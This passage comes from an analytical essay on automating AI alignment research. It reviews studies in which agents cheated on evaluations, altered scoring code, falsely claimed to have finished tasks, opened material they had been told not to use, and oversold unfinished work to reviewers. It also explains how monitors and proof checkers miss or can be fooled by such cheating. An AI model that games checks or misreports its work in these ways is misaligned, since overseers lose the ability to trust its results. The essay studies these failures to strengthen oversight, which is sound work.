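If the monitor in the study by Chen and colleagues also caught 55% of cheating and raised no false alarms, its 39 cases would imply about 71 in total, 32 of them undetected. The true number could well be lower, because Li and colleagues give a monitor no credit for noticing cheating if it points to the wrong command, whereas Chen and colleagues only needed to know whether a record contained any. Li and colleagues also inserted the cheating artificially in 128 of the 169 records, and real cheating may be easier or harder to spot. They found the other 41 with the help of an AI model, so the test excludes natural cheating that the model overlooked.

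A monitor can also correctly describe what an agent did without flagging it as cheating. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave agents a set of orders to process and a score for the share they completed. In one set of scripted examples, the agent raised its score by adding and completing orders that weren't part of the job. A monitor running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described this correctly but never flagged it, either in the first 5 examples or in 25 more. It caught all ten examples of the two tricks named in its instructions. The study is small and the monitor fairly weak, but the results suggest that a monitor given a list of known tricks may miss a new one.

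Agents have cheated in similar ways outside Anthropic's experiments. In early trials for *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve a language model through further training, one agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a model that someone else had already trained.

None of the 39 flagged methods became a reported result, but this is also only mildly reassuring. A cheat that raises the score and that the monitor misses is more likely to top its leaderboard than an honest method, so the ten winners deserve more suspicion than ten methods picked at random. The held-out tests and audits are a stronger defence because they would expose a method that merely imitated the visible benchmarks. They might not expose a shortcut that also works on the hidden benchmarks, as the maths and coding shortcuts did in the weak-to-strong study.

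Some of these outcome measures also depend on AI judgement. Certain benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and rated the main Petri audits. The same judge rated the models before and after training, so consistent leniency would make little difference to the comparison. But if training taught a model to misbehave in ways the judge doesn't notice, the audit would record an improvement.

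### Where the researchers draw the line

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that people already know how to measure. They were less careful in the first version, where the title said that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later title refers only to "well-characterized" failures. They also wrote at first that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. They now say only that they chose the evaluations in advance, which is more accurate because people selected the benchmarks and AI judges graded some of the answers.

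They also didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, as they would have to in a commercial model. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower than the half-hour training runs in this study. Others may be too new or rare to have a benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their results extend to research that is hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to escape review. Anthropic is similarly cautious about the weak-to-strong study. It chose that problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

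## The argument that errors in alignment research escape review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that where alignment research has no objective measure of success, AI agents could produce work that survives extensive human checking, indicates that a new model is safe, and is badly wrong. The argument has five premises:

1. Automated alignment research exists to produce an overall safety assessment, the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The assessment has to show a low risk. It also has to be calibrated, which means that of the agents it rates 90% likely to be safe, about nine in ten are.
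2. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. People therefore make systematic mistakes on these tasks that reviewers don't notice, and so do agents that learn from human feedback.
4. Such mistakes will be harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
5. Researchers can't safely wait for later events to expose the mistakes, because the event may be the deployment of a misaligned agent.

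The argument does not assume that the agents doing the research are scheming. Bowkis and colleagues accept that a scheming agent could sabotage the work, but they set that case aside. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the developers would then at least know that they had failed. The agents in their argument do what training taught them. If graders rewarded convincing reports, the agents write convincing reports, and some of these are wrong in ways the graders never noticed.

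### Which tasks are hard to supervise

The argument concerns fuzzy tasks that people judge unreliably. The two that matter most for a safety assessment are deciding what an indirect measure, such as an honesty test, implies about a model's alignment, and combining many such results into one probability. Fuzzy tasks can be easier to supervise when people judge them reliably. For example, nobody can write down complete criteria for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can reliably tell, so they can train a model to do it. The same is true of much ordinary writing.

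Work that looks crisp also involves similar decisions. An agent that attacks a model to expose bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them and interpret the model's response. A reviewer can rerun the code and get the same numbers without noticing that one of these choices was poor.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about how much of the field people can evaluate. The essay sorts research into three kinds:

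- **"Number go up" research** has a crisp measure, such as how often a model gives in to flattery.
- **Normal science** has no single measure, but experiments can test its hypotheses. Physics and biology are examples.
- **Conceptual research** has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle it, so people can only think and argue. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are examples.

Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. In one example, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, but it kept cheating and hid the intention. Researchers have to interpret this result, but they can test the interpretation's predictions with further experiments. Such experiments are also faster than those in biology, and a model's internals are easier to inspect than a brain.

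The two works disagree less than this suggests. Carlsmith regards a safety assessment as at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. They disagree about how much hard-to-supervise work comes before that assessment. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments alone, without major conceptual advances, could produce AI researchers as good as the best human ones. These AIs could then help with the conceptual work.

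The experiments on measurable failures partly support Carlsmith, since agents improved the scores on all ten failures. But on deception, the winning method did no better in an independent audit than one from the middle of the leaderboard, so somebody still had to judge what the score meant, even for a measurable failure.

Two replies to Bowkis and colleagues are attempts to shrink the fuzzy part further. One draws on how physical machines are tested, where engineers list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests cover and keep searching for situations they left out. This replaces part of a vague overall judgement with a number. The method doesn't help with a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test, a limitation acknowledged in the reply.

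The other reply is that agents might build a whole theory of alignment instead of testing one model at a time. Much of that theory could consist of proofs, which are crisp, but someone would still have to decide whether a proof's assumptions describe a real model, and that decision is fuzzy.

So there is good reason to believe that a safety assessment needs some judgements of this kind, but nobody has measured how many, or how often experts get them wrong.

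### Why later research may not correct the mistake

Other sciences also depend on unreliable judgement, and most still make progress. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists can correct such errors because their hypotheses are fairly easy to test. Correction works less well in psychology, where testing is harder.

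Developers may not get a second try after a mistaken safety assessment. By contrast, Carlsmith notes that they can usually recover from mistakes in research on making AI more capable, since they can repeat a failed training run. Physicists who believed in the aether also recovered, after wasting some effort.

One objection is that developers have already released models that misbehaved, recovered, and trained the next ones differently. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Developers can learn from failures this way as long as the failures are visible and small. The premise concerns the first failure that is neither visible nor small, and no data from today's models can show whether one will come. The premise remains conjecture, but a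 developer can want protection against such a failure without thinking it likely.

### Judging the research and judging the researcher

People seldom decide whether to believe research based on its content alone. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while someone who doesn't know the subject can look at the authors' reputations and how the book was reviewed.

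Most real judgements mix the two. A suspect's detailed and consistent alibi counts in their favour only because most people couldn't invent so much detail without contradicting themselves. The same alibi would prove much less if it came from a suspect who could. Likewise, a manager's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss ones that an employee has deliberately hidden, so it is adequate only if the manager has reason to trust the employee.

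This helps explain why peer review works as well as it does. Reviewers usually have good reason to think that the authors were trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to think this of an AI agent, so their trust in its work has to depend more on checking the output. An automated reviewer that reads a finished paper checks only the output.

Carlsmith suggests studying how an agent's behaviour carries over from easier work to research that nobody can evaluate directly. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. This assumes that the agent isn't deliberately manipulating the evidence.

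Another approach is to ask when delegating the work is justified, rather than how to prove that the agent is aligned. Scientists accept many results that they have never replicated, because they can question the authors and hold them responsible for mistakes. An agent can't be held responsible in that way. A laboratory might still reasonably delegate to it if the agent can handle cases that its instructions don't settle, if it does so predictably, and if people can find and correct its mistakes.

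These conditions are less demanding than proof of alignment, but checking them raises much of the original problem again. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test will seem predictable, and its mistakes will be hard to find, so the laboratory still needs evidence of how the agent behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates are the most plentiful evidence of this kind. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (mid-2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task, even though they showed they knew users wouldn't want this. Bowkis and colleagues cite two later figures from the developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

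Those figures describe extreme conditions and models that their makers have since replaced. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had reported much more cheating three months earlier. Its test has ten categories of work. In most, the task implies that the agent should work independently, and a clue leads to material it shouldn't use. In mathematical research, for instance, the agent has to prove an open conjecture by itself, and it cheats if it opens an archive containing a claimed proof.

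| | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, mathematical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra models | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) | 47% (GPT-6) | 90% (GPT-6) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 62% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 98% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash across the tests, but each model's rate of cheating varies from test to test. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of CheatBench's categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematical research runs. Small changes in wording also affect the rate. Changing one sentence of the instructions in a chess task sharply reduced cheating. As Phan and colleagues say, a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

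Even the lowest cheating rate adds up when agents do enough work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a laboratory's agents produced 1,000 studies a week and each offered one such opportunity, a rate of 0.8% would compromise eight studies a week, and a rate of 62.8% would compromise 628.

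Asking an agent about its own work isn't a reliable way to check it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in the institute's cybersecurity tests. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

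A model may also state good intentions in its reasoning and then act against them. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its own abilities. After the checking tool rejected seven designs, the model found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and opened the file in its next action.

All these rates count only cheating that the testers could recognise. They support the claim that agents often try to appear successful, but they can't show how many false results would get past a reviewer.

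In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes long projects in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold unfinished work and played down problems, mainly on tasks that were hard to check. Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped in straightforward cases. In harder cases, the write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor measure of progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but looked better.

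This is one researcher's experience with models that are no longer current, and Greenblatt was deliberately pushing them to their limits. Greenblatt saw about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on similar work, and Gray Swan's results for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit that forecast. But Greenblatt also thought the problem would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work, and much of a safety assessment consists of such tasks.

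### Whether better research judgement solves the problem

If agents made better scientific judgements than people, their mistakes might matter less. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, including one on making models resist adversarial prompts. The person or model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill from deciding the outcome.

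The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The human benchmark was strong because, for each problem, it was the best of the attempts by at least two of the 24 experts. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has improved more slowly.

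This is good evidence against any general claim that agents lack research judgement. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose solutions are easy to score, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to supervise. Two of their other findings are more relevant.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An alignment research agent that skips this step will sometimes report a safety improvement that is only noise, and a reviewer who sees only the better score can't tell whether the improvement is real.

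The other comes from a version of four of the problems that left out how the models' work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also known how they would be scored, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

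Without a score, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took its test questions from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually invent their own measures of alignment, and any flaw in such a measure would affect all the later research that relies on it. TasteVal's hidden score exposed the bad tests, but a laboratory measuring alignment would have no comparable score.

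### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human alignment research also contains undetected errors, but their fourth premise is that AI research will be worse in this respect. They give five reasons, some with much stronger evidence than others.

**Optimisation pressure.** Training agents on human approval or an automated reviewer's scores tends to leave the errors that the judges miss. The rewriting experiments and the few agents that disguised forbidden plans support parts of this mechanism. No experiment has yet shown that agents' errors become harder for human experts to find as training continues.

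Agents may make **alien mistakes**, which no person would make and which reviewers therefore won't think to look for. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to do that. But strangeness could also make some mistakes easier to notice, and nobody has counted how often it hides a mistake or exposes one.

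**More correlated research.** Copies of one model share their training, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. This claim has the best support of the five. Anthropic's agents tended to settle on one approach, and AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do. Human scientists also follow fashions, as they did with the aether, so the difference is a matter of degree.

More studies mean more errors in total, more connections between studies that a reviewer could overlook, and more pressure to review quickly. No one knows how much that pressure worsens experts' reviews of alignment research.

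**Arguments that people can't follow.** If a system is far more capable than people, a method for aligning it might depend on concepts that people don't have, though this is still speculation. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions submitted by models, and it found no components that were new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, people could still follow the agents' methods and check them much faster than they could have invented them.

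That experience supports the common argument that checking research is easier than producing it. The argument is strongest for well-defined tasks, where a reviewer can test an answer without knowing how it was found. It is weaker for questions such as whether an honesty test will still be valid for the next model, because the reviewer must work through much the same problem as the author.

Nobody has directly compared undetected errors in human and AI alignment research, so the fourth premise as a whole remains a conjecture. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test that uses completed projects whose results are too recent to be in the agents' training data. Researchers could give an agent the early notes and code from such a project and see whether it reaches the human team's conclusions.

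### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new agent is safe, and each doubles the odds (the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it isn't). If the odds start even and the papers are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

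Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. There is a 30% chance that the theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the odds are still even. The probability that the agent is safe is then:

0.7 × 99.9% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 85%

The risk has risen from about one in a thousand to about one in seven, although no paper contains a mistake that a reviewer could point to. More papers of the same kind don't help, because even with a hundred of them the risk is still 15%.

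The calculation simplifies by treating the papers as either fully valid or worthless, and by keeping the chance that the theory is false at 30% after the results are in. The results may also be evidence about the theory. Suppose that when the theory is true, a safe agent always gets a favourable result and an unsafe one gets it half the time. If a false theory would mean that every test comes out favourable whether or not the agent is safe, ten favourable results make the theory less credible, and the probability of safety drops to about 77%. If a false theory would instead mean random results, ten favourable results strongly support the theory, and the probability returns to nearly 99.9%. Tests that a model can recognise and pass are more like the case where every result is favourable.

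One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people will know that AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. On this view, the main cost of bad AI research is wasted effort, not false confidence, because a million AI papers might change people's minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. That is plausible for a careful reader, but it matters how the discount works. Suppose a team counts each paper as raising the odds by only 7%:

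| | 10 papers | 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent, each doubles the odds | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Treated as independent, each raises the odds by 7% | 66% | 99.9% |
| All depend on one assumption that is 30% likely to be false | 85% | 85% |

The discount makes the team more cautious than it needs to be with ten papers, but with a hundred the team is back at 99.9%, because it has discounted each paper while still counting them as independent. The team would need to limit how much a group of related papers can change its mind, which would require knowing which papers to group.

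It is often hard to know whether papers are independent of one another. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to group, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that three can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, suppose someone flips two fair coins and records each result and whether the two match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third, so someone who compared them in pairs would find no link. Having an agent select a few key papers does not solve the problem, because the assessment then depends on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

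Links can also appear suddenly. Before 2008, banks priced mortgage investments using correlations from years when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, loans that had seemed largely unrelated failed together. Similarly, a new agent might acquire an ability that all the earlier studies had assumed it lacked.

The arithmetic is undisputed, but the 30% is invented. Nobody knows what the real figure would be for a body of alignment research, or how well experts or agents would estimate it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents by having them forecast related events whose outcomes eventually become known.

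In the meantime, the example suggests that the studies worth adding are those that don't rely on the same theory as the first ten. An eleventh paper that depends on that theory leaves the probability at 85%, while one that doubles the odds without relying on it raises the probability to about 92%.

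## Checks that rely less on an automated reviewer's judgement

Automated reviewers share blind spots, and agents can learn to exploit them. A laboratory can rely less on the reviewers' judgement by having a computer verify proofs, having agents rerun experiments, auditing a random sample of results by hand, or having AI systems argue in front of a judge. Each of these checks still requires human judgement, but often on a narrower question than whether a study is convincing.

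### Formal proof

Formal proof requires the least trust in the author. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a programming language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, so persuasive writing does not affect the result.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge says that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, on four grounds:

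1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

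Only the first of these needed a mathematician's judgement, and it concerned one short statement. People still don't understand the whole proof. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians could therefore trust the result before they could follow the proof, and a laboratory would like to be able to do the same with research it has no time to read.

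But proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the false proof exploited a bug, which they fixed within an hour of receiving a report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could have let through a proof of any statement. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. An agent rewarded for getting proofs accepted might also find such bugs. Using several independent checkers makes them harder to exploit, and two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

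A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches its maximum. The correct version is that there is one point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every other point *y*. If a translator swaps the order of "there is an *x*" and "for every *y*", the statement becomes that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed statements, and a proof of the second would pass every mechanical check without showing that the function reaches its maximum.

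A different kind of mismatch affected OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem holds, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof, which is the one people read, is correct.

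Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and experts can still check a particular short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. But formal checking is far from universal, even in mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in more than 700 manuscripts from OpenAI had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after experts found a significant error.

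Few claims in alignment research can be stated precisely enough for a proof checker such as Lean to verify. One line of work tries to prove how well a model performs. Researchers can always do this by running the model on every example in a dataset and recording the results, but a good understanding of the model's inner workings should allow a much shorter proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that this has worked for toy models. For a complete language model, even a small one trained on simple stories, the errors in the explanation add up until the proof guarantees nothing useful. A better proof would still concern only performance on a particular dataset. Lean could not check a claim such as "this agent is not scheming", because there is no agreed formal definition of it.

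### Rerunning experiments

Most alignment research is experimental, and an agent can check an experiment by running it again. Rerunning it can expose invented numbers and code that doesn't do what the paper describes, which a reviewer who reads only the paper will usually miss. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 papers written by AI research systems. Human reviewers then reviewed those ten papers, and in 59% of their reviews they reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

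Salunkhe and colleagues measured how well agents can reproduce the central results of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper they chose one number in advance, along with the margin of error and a computing budget. The agent then had to obtain that number from an experiment it ran itself. The success rate depended on what the paper's authors had released:

| Released by the authors | Results reproduced by the best agent |
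|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The four agents in this test ran on fairly cheap models, so a laboratory with better ones should expect higher rates. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still had clear room for improvement in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which gave agents an hour and one graphics processor per task. Papers about language models were among the hardest to replicate, which is bad news for alignment research because much of it studies language models. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues mention a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

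With success rates this low, a failed replication is only weak evidence that a paper is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 studies are wrong, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the wrong ones. It succeeds on 37 studies and fails on 63, of which only 10 are wrong, so a failure raises the chance that a study is wrong from 10% to 16%. Many failures in the NeurIPS test were clearly the agent's fault. On average, unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their computing budget, and in 63 of 400 runs the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

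A success is much more informative, if it's real. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs in this test. It was told to treat the agent's report as unverified and trace every number to the run that produced it. An agent that copied the number from the paper scored zero. The grader's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders (an F1 score of 0.82). The grading is still an automated judgement, but on a narrower question than whether a paper is good.

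Agents working separately can also reach opposite conclusions. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

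Some of the conflict probably comes from different definitions of replication. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) ran a replication procedure twelve times on four papers, and the target results and rules for accepting evidence varied between runs. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents working without the original code matched the direction of 75% to 91% of estimates from social-science papers. Matching direction is a lenient standard, since many of the reproduced estimates were far from the originals in size.

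An agent may also run a much easier experiment than the original. One logbook from the ICML event, by JIghomena in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, concerned an alignment paper about how training can make models deceptive. The logbook's experiment gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths problems, and the model solved two. The logbook labels this as toy-scale and counts no claim as verified, but a laboratory that only counted attempted replications would miss the difference. Fixing the target in advance, as in the NeurIPS test, prevents this.

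Even an exact replication does not settle what a result means. In the earlier example of a model trained to avoid a deception monitor, a rerun would produce the same 25 flagged conversations but would not show whether the model had become honest. Rerunning the original code also repeats any bug in it. An agent that wrote the code from scratch would be more likely to expose the bug, but agents do worst at that task.

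### Human audits of a random sample

A laboratory that can't read everything can have experts check a random sample of the results its automated reviewer accepted. Suppose they check 100 results and find no serious errors. If 3% of all accepted results were seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 3% is the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures would be seriously flawed.

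This assumes that the auditors notice every serious error in the results they check. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6%, or 96 of the 1,601. A simple formula gives the approximate limit for any clean sample:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (results checked × share of serious errors that auditors notice)

| Results checked, no error found | Auditors notice all errors | Half | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
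| 100 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |

The last column uses roughly the detection rate of the medical reviewers in the BMJ experiment. If auditors caught errors as rarely as the conference reviewers in Shah's experiment, of whom at most 6 of 79 questioned the planted error, the limit for a clean sample of 100 would be nearly 40%. Auditors with enough time and access to the code should do much better. The laboratory can estimate their detection rate by secretly adding some results with planted errors.

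Audits take a lot of work but are feasible. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 82 papers, nearly six hours per paper, including second ratings of some. At that rate, a sample of 100 papers would take about 570 hours. Those scientists only rated criticisms that others had made, so an audit of the code and data would take longer.

If the auditors find one serious error in 100 results, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors rises to about 4.7%. The error may be more useful than the new limit, because the laboratory can search the other results for the same mistake.

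The limit applies to the whole set of accepted results, and the ones a laboratory uses may be worse. As with undetected cheating, the 48 flawed methods could include all ten winners. People should therefore check every result that a safety assessment depends on heavily, and randomly sample the rest. The laboratory should draw the sample only after the agents have finished, so that the agents can't take more care over the results people will check.

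### Debate and decomposition

Some questions are too large for an auditor to answer directly, even with plenty of time. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method for such questions. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to examine everything, because each side gains by pointing out the other's mistakes.

In a simplified version, an agent presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and states what it has established by the halfway point. Its opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until, after ten rounds, one step remains (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The judge checks only that step. If the whole argument is sound, the remaining step will be correct whichever halves the opponent chooses.

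Much of the case for debate is theoretical. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the original result was that a judge with limited computing power could reach correct answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, provided the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) develops a version that works when the debaters' computing power is also limited and that can handle questions involving chance. The correctness of its main method is one of the few results in alignment research that have been checked in Lean.

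The theorem allows the debate to draw on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement, provided that small changes in those answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion. A safety assessment may not meet this condition well. If its verdict depends entirely on whether a model recognised that it was being tested, a small change in that judgement could reverse the verdict.

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful, and develops methods that use a single model instead. A laboratory could get equal ability by using two copies of the same model, but the copies would share blind spots, and neither would tell the judge about a flaw they both missed.

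Bowkis and colleagues raise two further objections, which also apply to other ways of splitting a large question into smaller ones. First, some of the smaller questions remain hard to judge. For instance, someone may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

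The other objection is that even good answers to the parts may not determine the answer to the whole. Suppose an agent is safe only if ten claims are all true, and ten debates correctly conclude that each claim is 90% likely. The chance that all ten are true depends on how the claims are related:

- If they are independent, it is 35% (0.9¹⁰).
- If they are all true or all false together, it is 90%.
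- If exactly one of them must be false, it is zero.

Debate works best on a chain of deductions, where one faulty step invalidates the conclusion. In this example every answer is correct, so there is no faulty step to find. The judge instead needs to know how the claims depend on one another, as with the ten papers that share a theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, may help, though someone would still have to identify the connections.

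Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. These studies would be scored by how accurately a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. This would leave fewer results to combine. But if the original conclusions were wrong, studies that let the second agent predict them accurately would still score well.

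### Testing a whole review process

A laboratory would probably use several of these checks together. Their separate success rates don't show how many errors they would catch in combination, because different checks may miss the same ones, just as the members of an AI panel can.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that would directly measure how well reviewers catch errors. One team has an agent hide errors throughout a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of AI agents. The testers record which errors the second team misses, how serious they are and which review procedures work best. Unlike tests that plant one error in one paper, this one could include errors that reviewers can find only by comparing several studies. It would still cover only errors that the first team or its agent could think of, and a deliberately hidden error may look quite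 different from an honest mistake.

Their other proposal uses finished projects that are too recent for the model to know, as does their test of whether an agent can continue a project from its early notes. People who aren't experts in the subject try to solve the same problems with the model's help, so mistakes arise naturally and don't have to be planted. The researchers can vary how teams divide and review the work to see which arrangements most often lead to the known result. Few projects are recent enough, but using older models, whose training data end earlier, would make more projects usable.

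To test a review process on finished projects, the agents would need to work without access to the published results, and the researchers would have to be confident that those results were right. The test would also be skewed towards questions that people have managed to settle. A review process could do well on these and still fail to judge whether the next agent is scheming, because no finished project has answered that question.
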